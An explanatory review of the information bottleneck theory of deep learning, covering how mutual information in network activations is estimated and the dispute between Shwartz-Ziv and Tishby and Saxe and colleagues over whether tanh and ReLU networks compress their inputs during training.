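# Estimating mutual information in neural network activations, and the dispute over whether networks compress

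## Mutual information and how it is measured in a network

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Artificial neural networks turn an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, through a series of calculations. Since 2015, researchers have used mutual information to study how much information about the input remains after each calculation. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that a network first gains and then loses information about its input as it trains. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, found no such loss when they used a different mathematical function in the network. Researchers have since disagreed as much about how to measure mutual information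 as about how networks behave.

### Entropy and mutual information

The bit goes back to *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948). Shannon ignored what messages mean and measured information by the logarithm of the number of messages a sender could have chosen. A relay with two stable positions stores one bit, and ten such relays, which have 1,024 joint positions, store ten bits.

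When some outcomes are likelier than others, entropy takes the place of the simple count. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions that someone needs to identify the value of X. Eight equally likely values give 3 bits, and a value known in advance gives 0. (Some papers use natural logarithms and report the result in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

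Suppose now that a second variable, T, becomes known. The uncertainty about X that remains, on average, is the conditional entropy

H(X|T) = −Σ p(x,t) log₂ p(x|t),

where p(x,t) is the probability of the pair and p(x|t) is the probability of x given t. Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before and the uncertainty after:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = Σ p(x,t) log₂ [ p(x,t) / (p(x) p(t)) ].

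The right-hand form is symmetric in X and T, so I(X;T) also equals H(T) − H(T|X). Mutual information is zero exactly when X and T are independent, and it never exceeds the entropy of either variable.

For example, let X be one of eight equally likely pictures, four of cats and four of dogs. A network responds to each picture with one of four patterns of internal activity, T. Y is the correct label, cat or dog.

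| Input X | Activation pattern T | Label Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | a | cat |
| 3, 4 | b | cat |
| 5, 6 | c | dog |
| 7, 8 | d | dog |

Before we observe the network, the uncertainty about the picture is H(X) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Seeing pattern a narrows the choice to pictures 1 and 2, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and the same holds for the other patterns. So I(X;T) = 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The label has an entropy of 1 bit, and each of the four patterns determines it, so I(T;Y) = 1 bit. The other bit in T is information about the input that is irrelevant to the label, since it only separates one pair of cats from the other, or one pair of dogs from the other.

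### Layers, activations and training

A real network computes its patterns in layers. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, write the output of layer k as

h_k = σ(W_k h_{k−1} + b_k).

Each unit of the layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights (the matrix W_k), adds a constant called a bias (b_k) and passes the sum through an activation function σ. The results are the layer's activations, and T is the list of all of them for one layer.

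Two activation functions matter most in this dispute. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any number into the range between −1 and 1 and flattens out at both ends. Raising the input from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.76, but raising it from 3 to 4 raises the output only from 0.995 to 0.999. Functions that flatten out like this are called saturating. The rectified linear unit, ReLU, is max(0, u) for an input u. It turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its output has no upper limit.

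Training adjusts the weights and biases, which usually start at random values. A loss function measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct labels on a set of examples. Gradient descent computes the small change to the weights that would lower the loss fastest, applies it, and repeats. In the stochastic version, each step uses a random batch of examples instead of the whole set, which makes the steps noisy. One pass through the examples is called an epoch. The aim is generalisation, which means good performance on inputs outside the training examples.

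Once the weights are fixed, most networks are deterministic: the same input always produces the same activations. Chance enters only through the choice of the input. Knowing X therefore leaves no doubt about T, which means H(T|X) = 0, and when T takes discrete values

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = H(T).

In the cats and dogs example, the four equally likely patterns have an entropy of 2 bits, which matches the mutual information calculated earlier using H(X|T). In a deterministic network with discrete activations, mutual information therefore measures how widely and evenly the inputs spread over the activation patterns. But activations are normally real numbers. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves that when inputs vary continuously, I(X;T) is infinite for tanh and several other activation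 functions, at almost every setting of the weights.

### Two properties of mutual information

Much of the disagreement turns on two theorems. One is the data processing inequality. If a second layer T₂ computes its activations from a first layer T₁ alone, without another look at the input, then

I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂).

No calculation on T₁, however clever, can add information about X that T₁ lacks. The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* splits the information that the two layers jointly hold about X in two different ways:

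I(X;T₁) + I(X;T₂|T₁) = I(X;T₂) + I(X;T₁|T₂).

Each term with a bar is the information about X that one layer adds when the other is already known. The second layer adds nothing about X once T₁ is known, so I(X;T₂|T₁) is zero. The corresponding term on the right cannot be negative, and the inequality follows. Applying the inequality to each layer in turn gives a descending chain that starts at H(X). The same reasoning gives a second chain for the label, I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) and so on, so later layers cannot recover information about the label that an earlier layer loses.

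The other property is invariance. If a function f is invertible, meaning that one can always recover T from f(T), then I(X;f(T)) = I(X;T). By the inequality, applying f cannot raise the information. It cannot lower it either, because undoing f would then have to raise it again. An analyst can therefore rescale the activations, rotate them or relabel the patterns without changing the mutual information.

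Tanh always increases, so it is invertible, and outputs of 0.995 and 0.999 identify their inputs as surely as outputs of 0 and 0.76 do. Crowding activations together therefore loses no information as long as they remain distinct. ReLU, by contrast, maps all negative numbers to zero, and no later step can separate them, although other units in the same layer may still carry the difference.

Because of this invariance, mutual information also does not measure how hard a task is. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby concede that randomly shuffling the inputs leaves the mutual information unchanged, so it cannot by itself distinguish a simple deterministic rule from a very complicated one. They address this by making the rule slightly random, so that the probability of a label depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between the classes.

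### Estimates from samples of activations

The formulas above require probabilities, which an analyst seldom knows. Instead, the analyst has a set of N inputs and the activations the network produces for each. An estimator is a procedure that calculates a value for the mutual information from such samples.

The plug-in estimate replaces the true probabilities with observed frequencies. If 30 of 120 samples show pattern a together with the label "cat", the estimated probability of that pair is 0.25, and estimates like this go directly into the formula for I(T;Y). For I(X;T) in a deterministic network, only the pattern frequencies are needed. If four pictures drawn at random from the example produce patterns a, a, b and c, the frequencies are ½, ¼ and ¼, and the plug-in estimate is 1.5 bits. An estimate from four samples can never exceed the true 2 bits and is usually lower, which is a simple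 instance of limited-sampling bias.

Real-valued activations rarely repeat exactly. Binning makes them countable by dividing the range of each activation into intervals and recording only which interval the value falls in. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby cut the range of tanh, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins. Each bin is about 0.067 wide, so activations of 0.41 and 0.45 count as the same value, and so do 0.995 and 0.999. A layer's pattern is then the combination of bins across all its units. A layer of three units has 30³, or 27,000, possible combinations. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task had only 4,096 possible inputs, all equally likely, so they could run every input through the network instead of sampling X.

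The added-noise estimate takes another route. The analyst imagines adding a random number ε to each activation, usually from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and computes how much information about X would survive, I(X;T+ε). Continuous variables call for differential entropy, written h, which replaces the sum in the entropy formula with an integral over a probability density. In a deterministic network the only uncertainty about T+ε once X is known comes from the noise, so

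I(X;T+ε) = h(T+ε) − h(ε).

Geiger (2020) explains in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* that the estimate depends on how far apart the activations for different inputs are relative to the size of the noise. If the activations for N inputs are far apart, the estimate is about log₂ N bits. If they all coincide, it is zero, and if they form a few tight, well-separated clusters of equal size, it is about the logarithm of the number of clusters. Kernel density estimators, which place a small bell curve on every data point and add up the curves, behave the same way.

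Both methods require the analyst to choose a resolution, either a bin width or a noise size, and the estimate depends on that choice. A simple case is one Gaussian activation with standard deviation 1, plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. The mutual information between the activation and its noisy version is then ½ log₂(1 + 1/s²), a textbook formula given in MIT OpenCourseWare's notes. This comes to 3.3 bits when s is 0.1 and 6.6 bits when s is 0.01.

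Estimates can also violate theorems that hold for the true quantities. The second layer of a network computes its activations from the exact values of the first, not the binned ones, so the binned layers do not form the chain that the data processing inequality requires. Geiger reports a network with hidden layers of 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 units in which the binned estimate for the third layer stayed below that for the fourth throughout training. The third layer's 2 units offer far fewer combinations of bins than the fourth layer's 12.

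### The information bottleneck and the information plane

The reason for measuring I(X;T) in a network at all comes from an older idea about useful summaries. Shannon's theory does not say which part of a signal is worth keeping. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed to settle that with a second variable: the relevant information in X is whatever X reveals about Y. Their example is speech. A transcript has an entropy lower by orders of magnitude than the sound wave, so someone who wants only the words can throw away most of the signal. Someone who wants to know who is speaking would have to keep different parts of it. The task is then to find a summary T of X that makes

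I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

as small as possible. The first term charges for every bit kept about the input. The second gives credit for every bit about the label, and the number β sets the rate of exchange. At β = 0 the best summary maps everything to a single point, and as β grows finer detail becomes worth its cost. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, state the same trade-off as a constraint: make I(X;T) as small as possible while keeping I(T;Y) above a chosen threshold.

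With the eight pictures one can compute the objective by hand for several summaries.

| Summary T | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | I(X;T) − βI(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern per picture | 3 | 1 | 3 − β |
| Four patterns a, b, c, d | 2 | 1 | 2 − β |
| Two patterns: a with b, c with d | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| Two patterns: a with c, b with d | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A single pattern for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any β above 1, the third row is the best summary. It keeps the full bit of information about the label and nothing else, so it is a minimal sufficient statistic. The fourth row is just as compressed but useless, because it merges cats with dogs. When the input does not fully determine the label, the best summaries for different values of β trace out a curve, and no summary can do better than those on the curve.

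Tishby and Zaslavsky applied the idea to deep networks in 2015. They suggested that good layers should come close to this curve, and argued that a network must compress its input in order to generalise. They also proposed the information plane, the plot on which most of the later argument is based. Its horizontal axis is I(X;T) and its vertical axis is I(T;Y), so each layer is one point at each moment of training. In the example, the input itself is at (3, 1), the four-pattern layer at (2, 1) and the ideal summary at (1, 1). For the true values, the data processing inequality means that a deeper layer cannot lie to the right of an earlier one or above it. However, the inequality compares layers at a single moment and does not restrict how a given layer moves from one epoch to the next. A layer that moves up has gained information about the label, and one that moves left has lost information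 about the input, which is called compression.

### Three views of the measurements

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby hold that networks spend most of their training moving left in this plane, losing information about the input, and that this loss is largely why they do not overfit (memorise their training examples at the expense of new inputs). Saxe and colleagues reply that the movement comes from applying bins or noise that are not part of the network to a saturating activation function, and that it has no evident causal connection with generalisation. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) sets out a third view, which Geiger broadly shares. On this view, the true I(X;T) of a typical deterministic network cannot fall, but the estimates do reflect a real change, in which activations for different inputs move closer together.

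The dispute is partly mathematical, over whether a deterministic network has a finite I(X;T) that training can change. It is also statistical, because a finite value may still be impossible to estimate from any sample that researchers can collect. Two empirical questions are whether networks compress when someone measures I(X;T) well, and whether those that do generalise any better. Binned and added-noise values depend on a resolution that the analyst chooses, so it is also unsettled how much of a measured value reflects the network and how much reflects that choice.

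## The case that networks compress their inputs during training

The claim that networks compress began as a prediction in 2015, when Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed what a good layer should look like. Two years later, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported an experiment in which layers moved towards that ideal. Saxe and colleagues later divided the theory into three claims: that training has a fitting phase followed by a compression phase, that compression causes good generalisation, and that the random, diffusion-like behaviour of stochastic gradient descent causes the compression. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the other two.

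### What a good layer should keep

A statistic here is any function of the input. It is sufficient if it keeps all the information the input has about the label, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). The whole input is trivially sufficient. A minimal sufficient statistic groups the inputs as coarsely as possible without losing any information about the label, like the two-pattern summary in the cats and dogs example. Exact minimal sufficient statistics exist only for special distributions, so the information bottleneck is a way to find approximate ones.

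Tishby and Zaslavsky applied this standard to every layer, so that each should keep I(T;Y) high and discard as much as it can of what the previous layer passes on. They wanted layers to discard information because training data are finite. Tishby, Ohad Shamir and Sivan Sabato had proved that the label information measured on a training set can differ from the true value by an amount that grows as K|Y|/√m. K is the number of values T can take, |Y| is the number of labels and m is the number of training examples. Tishby and Zaslavsky replaced K with an effective number of values, 2^I(X;T).

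The raw input holds more information about the label than any layer does, but its K is so large that the guarantee is useless. Deeper layers hold less label information but have a smaller penalty, and the guarantee is best somewhere in between. They concluded that "Compression is thus necessary for generalization". The argument doesn't establish this, because the bound describes the worst case, and a network that compresses nothing may still do far better than that.

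They had no measurements yet, and they wrote that there was "no reason to believe" existing training algorithms would reach the optimum.

### The 2017 experiment

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose a task small enough to measure completely. Each input is a string of 12 binary digits, one for each of 12 points spread over a sphere, so there are 4,096 possible patterns. The label depends only on features that don't change when the sphere rotates, so the patterns fall into 64 families whose members are rotations of one another. A steep sigmoid function makes the label slightly random, and I(X;Y) is about 0.99 bits.

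The networks had up to seven tanh layers, with 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. The researchers trained 50 networks with stochastic gradient descent and added no penalty to keep the weights small or sparse. Each network had its own random initial weights and random selection of training patterns, which was 85% of the total in the main runs. To measure a layer, they ran all 4,096 patterns through the network and computed I(X;T) and I(T;Y) from the activations, using the 30 bins described earlier.

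Because this covers every possible input, the values are exact for the binned activations and have no limited-sampling bias, so any objection to them has to concern the bins. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) cites a theorem of Goldfeld and colleagues that I(X;T) is constant in a deterministic network if the inputs are discrete and the activation function always increases. For these patterns the constant is 12 bits, so the decrease during training was in the information that remained after the activations were sorted into 30 bins.

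At the start, the weights are random and the deeper layers lose much of the information about the label. Over the first few hundred epochs, every layer moves up the information plane as I(T;Y) rises. The paths then bend left as I(X;T) slowly falls for the rest of the 10,000 epochs, while I(T;Y) mostly continues to rise. Networks with different initial weights followed such similar paths that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby averaged them. They called the second phase surprising because the loss function does not reward a simpler representation. The two phases also appeared on an unrelated task, a "committee machine", whose label is the majority vote of several simple classifiers.

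When the network was trained on only 5% of the patterns, the first phase looked the same, but in the second phase the layers lost a lot of information about the label as well as the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attribute this overfitting largely to the compression itself. So in their results, compression helps only when the training set is large enough to show which differences between inputs matter.

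They also checked how close the trained layers came to the information bottleneck optimum. For each value of β, the theory gives the best possible assignment of inputs to values of T. For each layer, they found the β whose optimal assignment was closest to the actual one, then checked whether the slope of the optimal curve near that layer was 1/β, as the theory predicts. Five layers were close to the curve and matched its slope. By this measure, ordinary training reached the optimum, which Tishby and Zaslavsky had not expected.

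### From drift to diffusion

The proposed mechanism for compression starts from the noise that random batches add to stochastic gradient descent. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby recorded the mean and standard deviation of the gradient for every layer.

Early in training the network makes many errors, and the gradients from different batches point in largely the same direction. The mean gradient is much larger than its fluctuations, so the weights move steadily towards lower error. This drift phase raises I(T;Y). After about 350 epochs the error can fall little further, and the mean gradient shrinks far below the fluctuations. In this diffusion phase the weights move almost at random, although the gradient still corrects them if the error begins to rise. The diffusion phase began at the same epoch as the leftward bend in the information plane.

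This kind of wandering follows a Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how the probabilities of a randomly moving system's possible states change over time. In the long run the weights settle into the distribution with the highest entropy compatible with a low training error. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argue that this also maximises H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains when T is known. The intuition is that random changes to the weights scramble input features that do not affect the error and preserve those that do. Since H(X) does not change, I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) must fall.

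The weak link is the step from the weights to the inputs. The entropy of the weights concerns how much they might vary from one training run to another, whereas H(X|T) concerns a single network whose weights are known numbers. The 2017 paper left the rigorous analysis for later. Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis by the first author of that paper, supplies one in a chapter written with Amichai Painsky and Tishby. It divides the weights into w\*, their values at the end of the drift phase, and δw, their random displacement since then. Before the activation function, a unit in the next layer then receives

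w\*·T + δw·T + Z,

where Z is a very small measurement noise. In a wide layer the first two terms behave like independent Gaussian variables, so the chapter treats the first as a signal and the second as noise. The information that gets through is then at most a sum of terms of the form ½ log(1 + A/λ), one for each direction in the space of weights, where A is the strength of the signal and λ that of the noise. In directions that do not affect the error, λ keeps growing as the weights diffuse, and the terms shrink towards zero.

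However, δw·T is noise only to someone who does not know δw, because in a network with known weights it is a function of T. As Z shrinks to zero, the bound stays finite, but the information between two layers of continuous activations in a fixed network grows without limit. The bound therefore applies to an observer who is uncertain about the weights, whereas measurements of I(X;T) for the information plane treat the weights as known.

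The timing is better evidence. Shwartz-Ziv varied the batch size and found that the later the gradients switched to diffusion, the later compression began, in a roughly linear relation. The two are clearly correlated in these networks, but both might follow from something else, such as the training error levelling off. One way to find out is to train on the full set of examples, without batch noise, as Saxe and colleagues did.

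Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also used diffusion to explain why extra layers help. In simple diffusion, entropy grows with the logarithm of time, so the time required rises exponentially with the amount of compression. Splitting the compression across layers therefore reduces the total time. Compressing by 6 units in one step takes a time proportional to e⁶, or about 403, while three layers that compress by 2 units each take 3e², or about 22. In the experiment, a network with one hidden layer still had a low I(T;Y) after 10,000 epochs, while one with six had all the relevant information at its output within 400. However, diffusion began only shortly before epoch 400, so it had little time to contribute to this difference.

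### Why fewer bits should improve generalisation

Shwartz-Ziv turns the 2015 argument into a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on its training examples and its error on new inputs. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding generalization error with input compression*, explain the reasoning in simple terms. It starts from a standard result about a learner who picks one rule out of R candidates after seeing m examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

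gap² ≤ (log R + log(2/δ)) / 2m.

The more candidate rules there are, the easier it is to find one that fits the examples by luck. With two labels and n distinguishable inputs, there are R = 2ⁿ possible rules, so log R is n bits.

The next step is to count the inputs that a layer distinguishes. A source with entropy H(X) produces about 2^H(X) "typical" inputs, all roughly equally likely. Each value of T merges about 2^H(X|T) of them, which leaves 2^H(X) / 2^H(X|T) = 2^I(X;T) groups. Using this number for n gives

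gap² ≤ (2^I(X;T) + log(2/δ)) / 2m.

Removing one bit halves the first term, so M bits of compression are worth as much as multiplying the training examples by 2^M.

The effect would be large in the 2017 task, whose larger training sets had about 3,480 examples. With δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap for a layer that keeps all 12 bits is 77 percentage points, which is useless because random guessing is wrong only half the time. A layer that kept only the rotation family of each pattern would hold at most 6 bits, and the bound would drop to about 10 points.

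### Whether the premises of the bound hold

The count of typical inputs comes from a theorem about sequences whose length goes to infinity. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues point out that the entropy of the input then goes to infinity too, which makes the bound meaningless. When the entropy is finite, atypical inputs can remain common. In their example, a string has 2³⁰ digits, each 1 with probability 2⁻³⁰. A typical string contains a single 1, but about 26% of strings contain more. A correct proof has to allow for such inputs, and it replaces the exponent with 6H(X)/ε, where H(X) is the entropy of whatever the classifier receives and ε is the gap one is willing to accept. Even when H(X) is only 2 bits and ε is 1%, some problems require 2¹⁰⁰ examples.

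A more serious problem is that the count assumes a grouping chosen without looking at the training data, while a network learns its grouping from that data. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues describe an encoder that maps every training input to its own label. On the training set, T has 1 bit of information and the error is zero, but nothing determines how the encoder will treat any other input. Shwartz-Ziv accepts that learning the encoder can lead to considerable overfitting, but replies that stochastic gradient descent avoids it because of how the diffusion phase works. If so, a low I(X;T) is not enough for the guarantee, which also depends on the training method.

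It is also unclear which value of I(X;T) to use in the bound. In a deterministic network with an activation function like tanh, I(X;T) is either infinite or equal to H(X) throughout training, so the bound cannot improve. The binned value does fall, but the later layers receive the exact activations and can give different labels to two inputs in the same bin. The number of occupied bins therefore does not limit the rules the network can learn.

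Galloway and colleagues avoided this last problem by studying infinite ensembles of infinitely wide networks with random initial weights. For each input, the outputs of such an ensemble follow a Gaussian distribution, so I(X;T) is finite and can be bounded closely. They trained thousands of these models to separate pairs of image classes and counted how often the real gap stayed below the bound, which should happen about 95% of the time at the confidence level they chose.

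| Images | Measured during training | Measured at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 100% | 100% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 93.6% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 59.3% | 68.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 44.5% | 27.0% |

The models broke the bound far too often on the last two sets for it to be a guarantee, although the best-performing models stayed within it on all five. It may still be a useful indicator, since it often rose when the researchers trained models on random labels, which a model can only memorise. In the training run they traced in most detail, the bound rose along with I(X;T) during training. Knowing that I(X;T) is low can therefore be useful even when no compression phase occurs.

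Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a different bound, which also grows with the amount of unnecessary information in the hidden layers. In many of their experiments, that amount correlated with the generalisation gap. They describe reducing this information as one way to control the gap, but "not the only or necessary way", which is much weaker than the 2015 claim.

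### The reply about determinism

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby devoted a section of the 2017 paper to "the crucial role of noise", by which they meant the slight randomness of the labels. Because of this randomness, families of patterns in their task differ in how likely each label is, and an ideal layer has to preserve those differences. Depending on the rule, this may take up to 6 bits, whereas 1 bit would be enough if the input fully determined the label. This is a good answer to the complaint that mutual information ignores how hard a task is. However, the label noise doesn't affect the mapping from the input X to the layer T, which stays deterministic.

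Shwartz-Ziv argues that computers store numbers with finite precision, so activations are always binned to some extent, and that saturation can merge different inputs permanently. Both points are true. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, tanh rounds to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 9. But just below 1, the same arithmetic can distinguish values as close as 0.00000006 apart, and the bins in the 2017 experiment were about a million times wider. Finite precision therefore makes I(X;T) finite, but not equal to the value measured with 30 bins. Shwartz-Ziv adds that diffusion makes the mapping between the layers of a large network "effectively stochastic", but this again treats uncertainty about the weights as noise in the network.

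Neither argument would be necessary for a network with real noise between its layers. Tishby and Zaslavsky had already said in 2015 that getting closer to the optimal curve requires a stochastic mapping between layers.

### The expectation for larger networks

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby expected the change between phases to become "even sharper for larger networks", because it depends on the combined statistics of many weights. They did not estimate mutual information in large networks. On MNIST they examined only the gradients, found the same switch from drift to diffusion, and suggested that this switch was enough for compression to occur.

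Shwartz-Ziv later measured a tanh network with layers of 500, 250, 100, 50 and 20 units on MNIST, and found that the binned I(X;T) fell after the switch. The main safeguard of the 2017 experiment was that it ran every possible input through the network, which cannot be done with images. Even the 20-unit layer has 30²⁰ possible combinations of bins, while MNIST has only 70,000 images. For a 32-layer ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Shwartz-Ziv reported the gradients and the Gaussian bound instead of estimating I(X;T). The bound fell during the diffusion phase, but it falls whenever the weights diffuse in this way, whether or not the layers lose information about the input.

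## The case that the measurement produced the compression

In a paper for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), extended in 2019, Saxe and colleagues attributed the compression reported in 2017 to the way activations were binned. They argued that growing weights push tanh units into the flat parts of the tanh curve, where many different activations share a bin, so the measured information falls.

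### From tanh to ReLU

Saxe et al. (2018) first ran the 2017 code with batches of 256 patterns and got the same two phases, in which I(X;T) rose and then fell. Then they switched the hidden layers from tanh to ReLU. Because ReLU has no upper limit, they took the smallest and largest activations across all epochs and divided that range into 100 equal bins. I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Only the output layer compressed, and its two units use a sigmoid, which flattens at both ends as tanh does. The ReLU networks still generalised well.

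A task with 4,096 inputs and a handful of units per layer could be a special case. Saxe and colleagues therefore trained larger networks on MNIST, with hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 units, and used added noise instead of bins. If t₁, …, t_N are a layer's activations for N test images and the noise has variance σ², their kernel density estimator gives the upper bound

I(X;T+ε) ≤ −(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ [ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖² / 2σ²) ].

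The inner sum roughly counts the images whose activations lie within about σ of image i's. If no image has such neighbours, the bound reaches its maximum of log₂ N, or 13.3 bits for the 10,000 test images. Doubling σ in the same formula gives a lower bound.

With σ² = 0.1, the tanh layers compressed and the ReLU layers did not, again except at the output. This evidence is weaker than that from the small task, because the computation required limited it to a single training run. With bins 0.5 wide, the binning estimate for every layer of the same ReLU network rose to the maximum of log₂ N, as Geiger points out. At that resolution every image has its own pattern, so the estimate doesn't measure how close together the patterns are.

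On the 2017 task they also tried softsign and softplus. Softsign, x/(1+|x|), flattens at both ends but more slowly than tanh, and networks using it compressed modestly. Softplus, ln(1+eˣ), is a smooth version of ReLU, and networks using it did not compress. An estimator based on distances between nearest neighbours also found compression in several tanh layers and none in the ReLU layers.

### One unit, worked by hand

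Saxe and colleagues used a network with one hidden unit to explain the difference. The input X is a number drawn from a standard normal distribution, the unit computes h = tanh(wX), and T is the bin that contains h. They used 30 bins, but four bins with edges at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 show the same effect.

X determines T, so I(X;T) = H(T), and only the probabilities of the bins matter. Tanh reaches 0.5 when its input is 0.549. The activation therefore lands in one of the two outer bins when X is more than 0.549/w from zero, and otherwise in one of the two inner bins. Let q be the probability of an inner bin. The sign of X always contributes exactly 1 bit, and the choice between inner and outer contributes the rest:

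I(X;T) = 1 − q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

At w = 10 the cut-off is 0.055, and a standard normal variable falls within that distance of zero with probability q = 0.044. The last two terms are 0.20 and 0.06, which bring the total to 1.26 bits. The table gives the result for four weights, and its last column gives the result for a ReLU unit, h = max(0, wX), with bins 0.5 wide.

| Weight w | Cut-off 0.549/w | q | tanh, four bins | ReLU, bins 0.5 wide |
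|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.75 | 0.994 | 1.05 bits | 0.05 bits |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.508 | 2.00 bits | 1.21 bits |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.044 | 1.26 bits | 3.56 bits |
| 100 | 0.0055 | 0.004 | 1.04 bits | 5.33 bits |

The mutual information estimate for the tanh unit rises to 2 bits and then falls back towards 1 bit, where T contains little more information than the sign of X. A growing weight is enough to produce both phases, without labels, batches or noise. The unit itself loses no information about X, because tanh is invertible.

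With ReLU, the negative half of the inputs always lands in the bin that contains zero. The positive half spreads over a range that grows in proportion to w, while the bins keep their width. Once w is large, doubling it spreads the positive inputs over about twice as many bins, which adds 1 bit for half of the inputs, or about half a bit on average. The estimated mutual information only rises as w grows, because ReLU has no upper limit near which activations could collect in the same bin.

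Real layers have more units, but a similar limit applies. Three fully saturated tanh units can produce only 2³ = 8 binned patterns, so they hold at most 3 bits, however many bins are used.

The explanation requires the weights to grow during training, which Saxe and colleagues argue is almost unavoidable with tanh. Close to zero, tanh(u) is almost equal to u, so a network with small weights can compute only a nearly linear function. To learn anything else, it needs weights large enough to reach the curved part of tanh. Saxe and colleagues measured the weights and found that they did grow. In histograms of the activations, the values from the last three tanh layers ended up in the top and bottom bins.

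They then changed only the bins, spacing the edges evenly along the input to tanh instead of its output, which makes the bins much narrower near −1 and 1. The information then kept rising with w in the one-unit model, and most layers of the 2017 network no longer compressed. When they binned at full machine precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. Only the smallest layers near the output lost information, close to the end of training, when tanh had saturated so far that different activations rounded to the same number. A network on a real computer can therefore lose some information through saturation, but in fewer layers and much later than the 30 bins suggest.

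### Whether a better estimator would settle it

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby answered the paper in 2017 on ICLR's public review forum. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022) recount the exchange in *Information Bottleneck*. In a reply titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together", Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote that "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues responded by adding the kernel density and nearest-neighbour experiments, which still showed no compression in ReLU layers.

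They also argued that the choice of bins or noise is a separate question from the accuracy of an estimator. In the one-unit model, for example, every value in the table is exact for its bins, so no better estimator could change the rise and fall in the tanh column. Different bins would change it, because they define a different T. A perfect estimator of the true I(X;T) would not help either, because for this unit I(X;T) is infinite at every weight except zero.

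This refutes the charge of bad estimation on the 2017 task, where both groups simply counted patterns. The charge is stronger on MNIST, where the estimator gives only upper and lower bounds. Noshad, Zeng and Hero (2018) report in *Scalable Mutual Information Estimation Using Dependence Graphs* that the upper bound was sometimes twice the lower one.

But the distinction also undermines the finding that ReLU networks do not compress. The ReLU column rises only because the bins keep their width while the activations grow. If the bins widened in proportion to w, T would be the same function of X at every weight, and the column would be flat. The rise with ReLU therefore depends on the choice of resolution as much as the fall with tanh does. Saxe and colleagues wrote in their 2018 abstract that ReLU networks "in fact do not" compress. They kept those words in the 2019 version, but added to its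 abstract that the original findings "reflect assumptions made to compute a finite mutual information metric", and claimed in its discussion only that functions like ReLU "do not always compress".

#### Bins that adapt to the layer

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, criticized the use of a single binning range for all layers and epochs. In their ReLU networks, the largest activation could differ by a factor of 100 between layers and epochs. With a single range, a layer's activations may be so small that they all fall into the lowest bin, and the layer appears to hold no information. When its activations later grow, the estimate rises, even if the layer separates the inputs no better than before.

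Chelombiev et al. (2019) trained small networks on the task from Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), using 50 random initialisations for each activation function. They set new bin edges for every layer at every epoch so that each bin held the same number of distinct activation values. As a check, they used a kernel density estimator and scaled its noise variance to the largest activation in the layer at that epoch.

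The ReLU networks behaved inconsistently. In some, the hidden layers compressed early and then gained information, while in others they only gained information or hardly changed. Averaged over the 50 initialisations, I(X;T) was roughly flat. Tanh networks compressed most, but networks using three functions that do not saturate at both ends (ELU, Swish and a shifted softplus) also compressed on average. This is good evidence that saturation is not the only way to get compression, although Chelombiev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive their methods rigorously.

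The adaptive values are harder to interpret. With one tanh unit and four equally full bins, the information is 2 bits at every weight, because increasing w changes the activations but not their order. Adaptive bins therefore remove the effect that the one-unit model describes. Any fall in the adaptive values must have another cause, such as units whose activations start to move together, or a ReLU unit that outputs zero for more and more inputs. Geiger finds the results particularly difficult to interpret because the bins are narrowest where activations accumulate. The bins can therefore hide crowding that would show up at a fixed resolution.

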